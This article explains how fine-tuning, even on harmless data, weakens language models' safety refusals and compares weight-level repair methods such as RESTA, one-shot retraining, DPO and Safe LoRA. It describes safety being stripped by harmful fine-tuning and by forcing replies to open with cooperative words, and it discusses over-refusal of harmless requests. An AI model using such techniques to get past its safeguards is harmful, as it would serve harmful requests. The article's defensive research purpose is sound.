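# Does finer localization of safety in a model's weights make its restoration more reliable?

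## What it means to lose and restore safety in a model's weights

Large language models such as Meta's Llama go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with harmful acts. Researchers nearly always measure "safety" as this trained habit of refusing, which is much narrower than the word's everyday meaning. Developers often train a finished model further on their own data, and this fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the data are harmless. Many methods now exist for restoring the refusals by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some retrain the whole model. Others start with localization, which means finding the part of the model responsible for refusing, and change only that part. It may be a few layers, some neurons or a scattering of single weights. Experiments are needed to tell whether locating that part more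 precisely makes the repair more reliable.

### The parts of a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, each list has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each vector as a running total, the "residual stream", to which every component adds something.

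Each layer has an attention block, made up of attention heads, and a feedforward block, or MLP, made up of neurons. A head weights earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and copies information from them into the current token's vector. The MLP processes each token separately. Some of a neuron's weights determine which pattern in the vector it responds to, and others are added back to the vector in proportion to the strength of that response. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. At this level, a refusal is a high probability for words like "I can't help with that" after a harmful request. When a small set of heads and neurons together produce a behavior, researchers call the set a circuit.

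Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer then trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The shared dimension, here 16, is called the rank. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as before.

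Rank has a geometric meaning, which singular value decomposition (SVD) brings out. SVD rewrites any weight change ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the incoming vector that lies along one direction v, scales it by a strength σ, the singular value, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The few strongest pieces often account for most of the change, and keeping only the strongest k gives the closest possible rank-k approximation. For example, if a change adds (2, 2) to the first row of a 2×2 matrix and (1, 1) to the second, all four entries change, but there is only one piece because the second row of the change is half the first. A method that works in a low-rank subspace keeps or edits a few such directions and leaves the others alone.

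The shares below are calculated from the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025).

| Unit | Numbers in one unit | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 8.03 billion | 100% |
| One layer (of 32) | 218 million | 2.7% |
| LoRA of rank 16 on every matrix in the layers | 42 million trained | 0.5% |
| One attention head | 1.05 million | 0.013% |
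| One MLP neuron | 12,288 | 0.00015% |
| One weight | 1 | 0.00000001% |

The figure for a head excludes the key and value weights it shares with three other heads. The figure for an MLP neuron includes three vectors of 4,096 weights each, but some studies count a single row or column as a neuron, which is a third as many weights. Circuits vary in size, but one with ten heads and a thousand MLP neurons would contain about 0.3 percent of the model's weights.

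Granularity in the table means the size of the unit, which can be small even when the edit is large. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined several kinds of "safety region", meaning any set of weights that a method labels as responsible for safety. One kind consisted of single weights, in some settings the top-scoring 1 percent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that would be about 70 million weights, or a third of a layer, even though single weights are the finest possible granularity. LoRA trains only 0.5 percent as many numbers as the model has, and its update is limited to a few directions, but the merged product BA can alter every entry of every matrix it applies to. Here those matrices contain 87 percent of the model's weights.

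### How a model gains its refusals and loses them

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes two main stages of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on harmful requests paired with safe responses, and on "borderline" requests, which only look harmful, paired with helpful answers. One borderline request asks how to steal the spotlight from a friend. In the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), the model sees a better and a worse response to the same request, and training shifts probability toward the better one. Meta tracked the rates of safety policy violations and false refusals throughout, and found them harder to balance in small models. The 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety.

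Later fine-tuning has a simpler objective, which is to make the answers in the new dataset more probable. If the dataset contains no refusals, nothing in that objective preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness score is the average grade, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5. Fine-tuning for one pass through Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two other harmless datasets, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, reduced safety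 by a similar amount, and deliberately harmful data reduced it far more.

The effect persists in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. The two studies can't be read together as a trend, because Guo and colleagues trained more aggressively and used a different judge. Their training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 68.6 to 55.0, but it weakened refusals far more than knowledge. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, ASR was only 2.4 percent after the same 100 examples, though it rose to 44.8 percent after 5,000.

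The cause is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting, or an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Another common explanation blames particular training examples that push the weights against safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and Llama's attack success rate still ended above 52 percent. Their own explanation is that the model still recognizes harmful requests but its last layers stop turning that recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the intermediate layers, the scores of refusal words still rose toward the end of the network, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher. If that is right, a repair only has to reconnect recognition to refusal, which is much easier than teaching the model to recognize harmful requests again.

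### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

A model can get a perfect ASR by refusing every request. On a test with 100 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, Model A answers 4 of the harmful requests and refuses 20 of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 4%. Model B refuses everything, so its ASR is 0% even though it answers none of the harmless requests.

| | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
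|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 8% |
| Model B | 0% | 100% |

On ASR alone, model B is perfect. Nobody would want to use it.

The right-hand column is over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the usual test for it. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill time at an airport, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2 (the 70-billion chat version), with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

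The other check is utility, or performance on ordinary tasks, which covers both the task the developer fine-tuned for and general benchmarks. It doesn't replace an over-refusal test. Many multiple-choice benchmarks only compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so a model can do well on them and still refuse many real requests. Averaging benchmark scores can also hide a large drop on one of them. In one of the repairs by Guo and colleagues, MMLU rose by half a point, a science benchmark fell by about as much, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell 10.6 points. The average of the three would show a loss of about 3.6 points.

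### What counts as a repair, and as a reliable one

This literature often discusses three kinds of work together. Restoration brings back a model's refusals after they have weakened. Protection limits what fine-tuning can change, to prevent this loss. Strengthening changes the model before fine-tuning so that it refuses more consistently or better retains its refusals afterward.

Guo and colleagues tried strengthening, protection and restoration. For strengthening, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and both versions reached an ASR of zero. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, ASR was 85.7 percent for the lightly strengthened version and 59.6 percent for the heavily strengthened one, compared with 75.4 percent for the model with no strengthening. An ASR of zero before fine-tuning therefore poorly predicts how much safety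 will remain afterwards. For protection, they used LoRA, which worked well for small datasets and poorly for large ones. For restoration, ten safety examples were enough to bring ASR back to zero after the fine-tuning on 100 examples.

The three also suit different people. Only someone who controls the fine-tuning can use protection. A company that downloads a model somebody else has already fine-tuned can only restore it. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. Much of the work on localization aims at protection, by finding the safety region and freezing it. Success at that is weak evidence that editing the same region would repair a model that has already been damaged.

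"Reliable" is a slippery word for a repair, and it covers at least three separate demands.

Reliable restoration can mean that safety comes back across different models and different kinds of damage. Zhang and colleagues repaired models with six general fine-tuning methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO restored safety best overall, but not when the damage came from LoRA or its compressed variant, QLoRA. Most attempts to weaken the safety of Google's Gemma 2 had failed, and some of the repairs made it less safe.

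A reliable repair should also keep utility, without a jump in over-refusal. DPO, the strongest method on Llama, also cost the most utility.

The last demand is that the repair survives a re-attack, meaning further fine-tuning that weakens safety again. The people doing that fine-tuning may mean no harm, as the Alpaca results show. Zhang and colleagues alternated damage and repair over several rounds and found that utility suffered and that both damage and repair became increasingly difficult. A repair can meet one of these demands and fail another, so a low ASR measured once, right after the edit, leaves most of them untested.

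### Narrow edits and concentrated safety

How narrow an edit is and how concentrated safety is in the model are different questions, but they are easy to confuse.

Guo and colleagues directly measured how concentrated safety is in the weights, using the Fisher matrix, which records how strongly the model's output probabilities react to a small change in the weights in each direction. For refusals, the single most sensitive direction in each weight matrix accounted on average for 49 percent of the sensitivity they counted, compared with 27 percent for science questions. By this measure safety is fairly concentrated. But they successfully repaired it with ordinary training on a handful of safety examples, which did not target those directions.

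The reverse can also happen. The same researchers made damaged models begin each reply with a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". ASR fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the heavily strengthened Llama, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the lightly strengthened one. This intervention changes no weights, so its success doesn't show which weights hold safety. A small intervention can change a behavior that depends on many other parts of the model. Used on every request, this one would presumably push the model toward refusing harmless requests too.

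The main argument for narrow edits is that they should do less collateral damage. The weights that produce refusals sit among weights used for arithmetic, grammar and whatever the developer fine-tuned the model to do. An edit that leaves 99 percent of the weights unchanged has fewer chances to damage those abilities. DPO reduced the model's utility in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and a narrower method might avoid that kind of loss.

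A narrow edit has to change the right weights. If fine-tuning damaged safety in several parts of the model and the edit reaches only one, the model will still comply with some harmful requests. If the localization method picked the wrong weights, the edit may do nothing, or may lower ASR by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Even correctly identified safety weights may not be separable from those used for ordinary tasks. A model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful, and Li and colleagues found that the two sets of weights overlap. They also point out that researchers disagree about where safety is located in a model, and even about what size of unit to look for.

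## Repairing the whole model

Several methods restore lost refusals without first choosing any layers, neurons or weights to repair, so they avoid the disagreement over where safety is located. Some of them train LoRA matrices instead of the full weights to save memory, but they add these matrices in standard places rather than places chosen for their role in safety.

### Adding a safety vector

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced an early example, RESTA. It builds on task arithmetic, an earlier method of adding and subtracting the weight changes that fine-tuning produces. If fine-tuning taught a model a skill, adding the same weight changes to another copy of the model tends to give that copy the skill too.

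RESTA applies this to refusals:

δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ δ_safe

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights, δ_safe is the safety vector, and γ sets how much of it to add. To get the unaligned model, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a copy of the finished chat model to comply with harmful requests. They then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's to get δ_safe. Subtracting the weights of the model from before safety training would usually capture helpfulness as well as safety, because developers usually train for both together.

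A model with three weights is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Unaligned copy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safety vector | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Repaired model (γ = 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The first and third weights return to their original values, and the second keeps what it learned. The repair is exact only because fine-tuning subtracted exactly half a safety vector. In a real model, nobody knows that amount. If fine-tuning subtracted λ safety vectors, the repair leaves a shortfall of (λ − γ)δ_safe, and a γ larger than λ pushes the model past its original state. The formula also assumes all the damage lies along this one direction.

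Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA, with γ fixed at 0.5, on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on five ordinary datasets: Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and math. On their own set of 550 harmful questions, the original model gave unsafe answers 2.2 percent of the time. Full fine-tuning raised the average rate across the datasets to 22.2 percent, and RESTA lowered it to 4.7 percent. After LoRA fine-tuning, RESTA lowered the average from 33.6 to 13.2 percent, still six times the original model's rate.

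The safety vector came partly from questions in that same set, so HarmfulQA, a benchmark with different topics, is a fairer test. On it, RESTA reduced unsafe answers from 10.6 to 1.5 percent after full fine-tuning, matching the original model, and from 18.2 to 5.9 percent after LoRA. The vector helped less in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of the 550 questions, the LoRA models averaged 53.6 percent unsafe answers before the repair and 27.4 percent after it, compared with 10.2 percent for the original model.

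RESTA lowered scores on the fine-tuned tasks by only about 2.4 percent on average after LoRA and 0.5 percent after full fine-tuning, and math scores didn't fall. However, *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) tested RESTA again and found a substantial loss in math reasoning. The difference between two whole models can include changes unrelated to safety, and how much harm they do probably depends on the models and on γ.

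### Retraining on a single refusal

The more obvious repair is to train the damaged model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it takes surprisingly few of them. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) restored refusals with a single example.

They chose it carefully. They collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, kept them separate from the test questions, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each. They then searched for the example s that minimizes the sum of two differences:

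D_harmful(original, repaired with s) + D_task(fine-tuned, repaired with s)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are and equals zero when they are identical. The first term favors an example that makes the model treat harmful requests as the original did, while the second favors one that leaves the model's behavior on the fine-tuned task unchanged. Each example's score depends on the model that results from training on it, so the problem is nested, and the researchers solved it with an approximate optimization method.

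In the winning example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and advises following security guidelines. The repair is ordinary fine-tuning on this one exchange for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.00002, which takes a minute or two of GPU time.

The table gives the attack success rate on 330 harmful requests. Here the researchers had damaged the models with 100 deliberately harmful examples, which is much harsher than ordinary fine-tuning.

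| Model | Original | After damage | After one-shot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

After repair, all three models refused more harmful requests than they had before they were damaged. Mistral, for example, scored 16.4 percent, compared with 23.6 percent originally. With 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, the repaired models scored almost the same, at 0.0, 17.0 and 10.6 percent. The method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where ASR fell from 96.4 percent to zero, though OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples.

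Zhang, He and colleagues also repaired models that had lost safety through fine-tuning on harmless database queries, math problems or dialogue summaries. Llama's ASR had risen to between 7.6 and 30.9 percent, depending on the task, and the repair returned it to zero each time. Across the three models and three tasks, no task score fell by more than 0.3 points.

Careful selection improved the repair, but even the worst example undid most of the damage. On a damaged Llama 2 with an ASR of 95.2 percent, three general refusals like the winning one brought the ASR down to 0.3 percent or less. Refusals about specific subjects did worse, and the least effective, about malware, left it at 16.4 percent.

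Adding more safety examples hardly improved ASR over the one-shot result and noticeably lowered the score on database queries, so the researchers recommend using only one. The likely reason is that each extra refusal shifts the model further toward the style and content of refusals, and nothing in the repair data shifts it back toward the task.

That raises the question of over-refusal, which the study didn't measure with XSTest or any similar benchmark. The closest it came was an appendix experiment on a variant of the repair, in which the researchers computed a safety update and adjusted its strength. Beyond about 1.2 times the normal strength, task performance fell rapidly, which they attributed to the model refusing harmless requests. The ordinary one-shot repair left task scores unchanged, and the repaired Llama 2 did as well as the original on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions.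 These results rule out a model that refuses everything. But a model could answer every database query and math problem, since these don't sound dangerous, and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. An ASR below the original level is a reason to check for such refusals.

### Were the refusals suppressed or erased?

Guo and colleagues found that models that had lost safety through training on harmless data could be repaired about as efficiently. Ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 ordinary ones. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

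The one-shot example concerns security checks, yet it restored refusals across a test covering 11 kinds of harm. A model probably could not learn what counts as harmful from so little data, so the result supports Guo and colleagues' explanation that the damaged model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition.

The "I'm sorry" prefix described earlier supports the same conclusion, because it restored many refusals without changing any weights. The models evidently retained the ability to refuse. The result is weaker evidence that they could still recognize which requests to refuse, since an apology might lead to a refusal whatever the request was. The study didn't try the prefix on harmless requests, which would have settled this. The prefix was also much less effective in the model with lighter safety training, so either suppression is only part of the explanation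 or a few words are too weak to overcome it.

In a third experiment, the researchers ran the same harmful prompt through a safe model and its damaged version. They copied the internal state from one layer of the safe model into the damaged one and let the damaged model continue from there. They then measured the gap between its scores for refusal words and for compliant words. Copying the state after the last layer recovered 96.9 percent of the safe model's gap.

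That number is less impressive than it sounds. The model converts the state after the last layer into its next word, so copying that state is almost the same as copying the answer. Copying the state after earlier layers is more informative. It recovered less, which means the damaged model's remaining layers turned a state that would have led to refusal back toward compliance. This fits the idea that fine-tuning disrupted a late step and left the earlier recognition mostly intact.

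Overall, suppression is the better explanation, mainly because the repair takes so little training. The handful of examples could instead have taught the model a new habit of refusing anything that sounds vaguely alarming, which would also produce a low ASR. Only an over-refusal test could distinguish the two explanations, and neither study ran one.

The evidence that few-example repair preserves utility also calls for caution. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the two Llama models in the recovery test scored only 30.6 and 27.6 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so the repair had little room to lower their scores. The LoRA versions are a better test because they still scored about 64 percent. After the repair, they gained around half a point to a point on MMLU, and their scores on BoolQ, the reading test, barely changed. The 10.6-point fall in BoolQ mentioned earlier came from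 the fully fine-tuned Llama with heavy safety training, and the matching Qwen model lost 13.0 points. A drop of that size in both model families is unlikely to be noise, so even a repair with 50 examples can substantially harm a model's other abilities.

### Using curvature to spare the task

Retraining can damage a model's other abilities, and one way to reduce that risk is to choose the direction of each update more carefully. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a restoration method that does this without identifying a safety region.

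Their method doesn't train on refusals. It makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, while limiting how much worse it may become at the fine-tuned task. In terms of loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to a text, the goal is:

maximize L_harmful(θ), subject to L_task(θ) ≤ L_task(θ_fine-tuned) + 0.1

The gradient of L_harmful gives the direction in the weights that raises the harmful loss fastest. Following it directly could ruin the task, because some directions matter a great deal to both. The method therefore multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix H:

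Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

H, the Hessian of the task loss, measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H shortens the step in directions where the loss curves sharply and lengthens it in flatter ones.

Suppose there are only two directions, the gradient of the harmful loss is (1, 1), and the task loss has a curvature of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The adjusted step is (0.1, 1). To a first approximation, it raises the harmful loss by 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and curvature adds ½(10 × 0.1² + 1 × 1²) = 0.55 to the task loss. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the harmful loss, (0.55, 0.55), would add about 1.66 to the task loss, which is three times as much.

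For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute. Bach and colleagues work only with the LoRA weights and approximate H⁻¹ from how the gradients change over a few small trial steps. They repeat the whole procedure three times, which takes a little over 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. This takes little compute, though it is slower than the one-shot repair.

They fine-tuned three models on the harmless Dolly dataset and tested them on 382 harmful prompts:

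| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

General abilities held up well. Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 76.4 to 60.2 percent during fine-tuning and rose to 75.1 percent after the repair. This recovery suggests that some of the regained safety may come from partly undoing the fine-tuning. Each repair update also shrinks the LoRA weights slightly, and shrinking them to zero would restore the original model. The fine-tuning can't have been undone very far, because Qwen's loss on the Dolly task rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, compared with 3.6 for the original model.

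The repair was also shallower than it appears from the table. When the researchers forced Llama 3.1's replies to begin with a few cooperative words, the original model complied with 47.4 percent of the harmful prompts, the fine-tuned model with 78.4 percent, and the repaired model with 63.0 percent. By this measure, the method recovered about half of the lost safety.

In six models, Bach and colleagues compared the loss on each harmful prompt before and after fine-tuning. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.995, while none on the Dolly examples was higher than 0.55. They take this as further evidence that fine-tuning leaves safety in place, but a correlation shows only that the prompts kept their relative order. If fine-tuning had made every harmful text more probable by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect and the model could still be much less safe. The repairs took little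 effort, which is stronger evidence that safety remains after fine-tuning.

Their comparisons don't settle whether using curvature is worthwhile either. Most of the rival methods protect the model during fine-tuning, and one strengthens it beforehand. All of them left Llama 3.1 with a higher harmful response rate than the study's own method did, 8.1 percent at best. The study didn't include plain retraining on a few refusals, the obvious alternative, or test for over-refusal.

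### Comparing ways of retraining

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* gives reasons to doubt that restoration is as easy as the few-example results make it look. Zhang, Li and colleagues damaged Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with six fine-tuning methods, then tried each of the six methods as a repair on every damaged version. Each repair used either 950 examples from one public safety dataset, safe-rlhf, or 500 from another, hh-rlhf. They judged the results on 1,900 unsafe questions, with three models voting on each answer.

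As noted earlier, DPO restored the most safety in Llama overall, though not after damage by LoRA or QLoRA, and it cost the most utility. For each pair of responses, it minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the safer response, y⁻ the worse one, π the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under the damaged model at the start. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls whenever the model shifts probability from the worse response toward the safer one, compared with where it began. Ordinary fine-tuning instead rewards the model for reproducing the exact words of the safe response. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that this makes it overfit to the wording, whereas DPO picks up the preference behind it.

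Repair with DPO reduced utility notably in Llama but only slightly in Gemma. Repairing one Llama version with LoRA on the hh-rlhf data also cut its average benchmark score, from 77.5 to 55.8. The researchers link this drop to weaker instruction-following, since many benchmarks count an answer in the wrong format as an error. When the damage had come from DPO or from IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals, some repairs made Llama less safe.

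The type of data probably explains much of why repair was difficult with hundreds of examples when one was enough for Zhang, He and colleagues. The one-shot example is a flat refusal, while the preferred response in the public datasets only has to be more benign than the alternative and may not refuse at all. The first round of repairing Llama on hh-rlhf with ORPO, which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a preference term, lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74 to 63 percent. Of the three datasets tried with ORPO, the most effective was one whose safe responses explicitly decline to answer.

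The tests differ as well. The 1,900 questions include requests for legal, financial and health advice, where it's less clear that a model should refuse, and the original Llama gave unsafe answers to 35 percent of them. A repair aimed at outright refusals might do well on the 330 requests in the one-shot study and less well on these questions. Nobody has run the one-shot method on this benchmark, so the disagreement is unresolved.

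### The standard for narrower methods

A method that locates safety before restoring it has to outperform training on a few examples, which takes very little compute. Ten training passes over one refusal reduced Llama 3's attack success rate from 95.5 percent to zero, so a similar drop from a narrow edit is not evidence that its location was useful. Both methods should repair the same damaged model and be tested with the same judge and questions, and the comparison should include the compute used to find the location. Outperforming DPO on utility would be a start, but DPO takes more compute than training on a few examples.

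A narrower method could still improve on whole-model repair by avoiding the BoolQ losses that Guo and colleagues found, holding up better when a reply begins with cooperative words, or restoring more safety in languages that the repair data doesn't cover. The most valuable comparison would be on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The whole-model repairs have no published XSTest scores, so researchers will have to run that baseline themselves to show that a narrow edit causes less over-refusal.

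## Repairing through low-rank subspaces

A low-rank repair changes a weight matrix in only a few directions, though it may alter every entry. If some directions affected only safety, a developer could restore refusals along them without affecting what the model learned from fine-tuning. Several such repairs restore refusals, but the evidence that their directions are specific to safety is much weaker.

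### Projecting an update onto a subspace

Most of these methods begin as RESTA does, by subtracting an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's. They do this separately for each weight matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The output directions of the k strongest pieces in the SVD of V define the subspace. If U is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the projection onto the subspace is

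P = UUᵀ

For a fine-tuning update ΔW, PΔW is the part inside the subspace and (I − P)ΔW is the part outside it, where I is the identity matrix.

Researchers disagree about which part of the update to keep. A repair should keep PΔW if movement along the alignment directions is harmless, but (I − P)ΔW if fine-tuning damages safety by overwriting those directions.

The share of "energy" kept describes how much of the update survives:

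share kept = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For example, suppose the update is (1, 2) and the subspace has the single direction (0.8, 0.6). The update extends 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 units along that direction, so the part inside the subspace is (1.6, 1.2) and the part outside is (−0.6, 0.8). Their squared lengths are 4 and 1, so projecting onto the subspace keeps 80 percent of the energy and projecting away from it keeps 20 percent.

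Energy measures only size. The smaller part could still be the one that does all the damage to safety.

### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known repair of this kind. It counts as restoration because it edits the LoRA update after training has finished. It needs no safety data. Hsu and colleagues used the base model from before chat training as the unaligned model. Bhardwaj and colleagues had avoided that choice because the difference between the base and chat models mixes helpfulness with safety. Hsu and colleagues also tried a chat model fine-tuned on harmful examples, and got very similar results.

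Their exact projection uses every direction in V, without a cutoff at k:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This has an odd consequence. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole space, and the projection leaves every update unchanged. In practice they preferred an approximation that is about 250 times faster to compute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW in the matrices where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold the developer sets.

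C multiplies the part of the update along each direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the strength of that direction in V, so it isn't strictly a projection. For a square matrix, the average of these factors is the typical size (the root mean square) of an entry in V. If alignment training changed a typical weight by 0.001, C shrinks the update to a thousandth of its size in the average direction, and shrinks it less in the strongest directions. Applying C therefore comes close to deleting the update and returning the matrix to its original aligned weights.

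The results fit this reading. Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA to two attention matrices in each layer, 64 in all for Llama 2. For the models trained only on harmful examples, utility below is the MT-Bench score (out of 10). For the others, it is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Matrices changed by Safe LoRA | ASR before → after repair | Utility before → after repair |
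|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | All | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | All | 94.9% → 6.4% | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 7 | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries plus 100 harmful examples | About 35% | 20.6% → 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |

When Safe LoRA changed every matrix, it returned Llama 2 almost exactly to its original ASR of 3.0 percent and MT-Bench score of 6.31, so discarding the fine-tuning would have done as well. Llama 3 also ended up close to its original ASR of 7.3 percent and MT-Bench score of 5.18.

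The summarization experiments are more impressive. Fine-tuning had raised Llama 2's ROUGE-1 score from 34 to about 50 percent, and the repair preserved nearly all of that gain while removing most of the damage to safety. But 57 of the 64 matrices kept their updates in full, so the choice of which matrices to repair may explain the success better than the choice of directions within them. Resetting the other seven to their original weights would be a simple test of this.

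Hsu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2's attack success rate was 86.7 percent, but its average harmfulness score from GPT-4 was only 2.25 on a five-point scale. Safe LoRA lowered these to 6.7 percent and 1.09. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.06 to 5.62, so the repair didn't reduce usefulness, at least on that benchmark.

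### Restricting directions during fine-tuning

The same geometry can also protect safety during fine-tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues observed in *AsFT* that weight changes orthogonal to the alignment direction quickly damage safety. Their method anchors fine-tuning to that direction to try to keep the model inside a narrow region of weights where it stays safe.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) looks for a direction in the model's internal activations instead of its weights. It proposes that the long early phases of training shape a model's behavior more deeply than later safety training does, so further fine-tuning tends to pull the model back toward its earlier state. The study defines a "reversion direction" from the training history and measures how closely the drift during fine-tuning follows it.

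The cosine similarity between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by the twentieth. Squaring 0.65 gives the share of the drift's energy along this one direction, about 42 percent. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but that is a fairly weak test because changes in a model's activations usually favor a few directions.

The intervention is better evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0 to 8.5 percent with little loss in task performance, so the direction plays some causal part in the loss of safety. The study doesn't claim that it is the only safety direction, and editing a direction after training may not work well even if blocking it during training does.

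### Writing the refusal direction back into the weights

A more recent method, SPECTRA, repairs a model after fine-tuning has weakened its safety. It takes a refusal direction from the original aligned model and writes it into one layer of the fine-tuned model (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*).

They find the direction by averaging the model's internal state over harmful prompts, averaging it over harmless ones, and subtracting. This gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and they choose the candidate with the strongest causal effect on refusals. Then they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and use SVD to find the main directions in the outputs of the weight matrix they intend to edit. If Π is the projection onto those directions and r the original refusal direction,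 the repair is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where α sets the strength. An output h = Wx then becomes

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r

The amount of refusal signal added depends on how much of it the output already contains within the harmful-prompt subspace. Suppose r is (1, 0), α is 0.5, and Π projects onto the direction of (2, 1). If a harmful prompt produces the output (2, 1), that output becomes (3, 1). If a harmless prompt produces (−1, 2), the output doesn't change, because it is at right angles to the subspace. But a harmless prompt whose output is close to (2, 1) is also pushed toward refusal.

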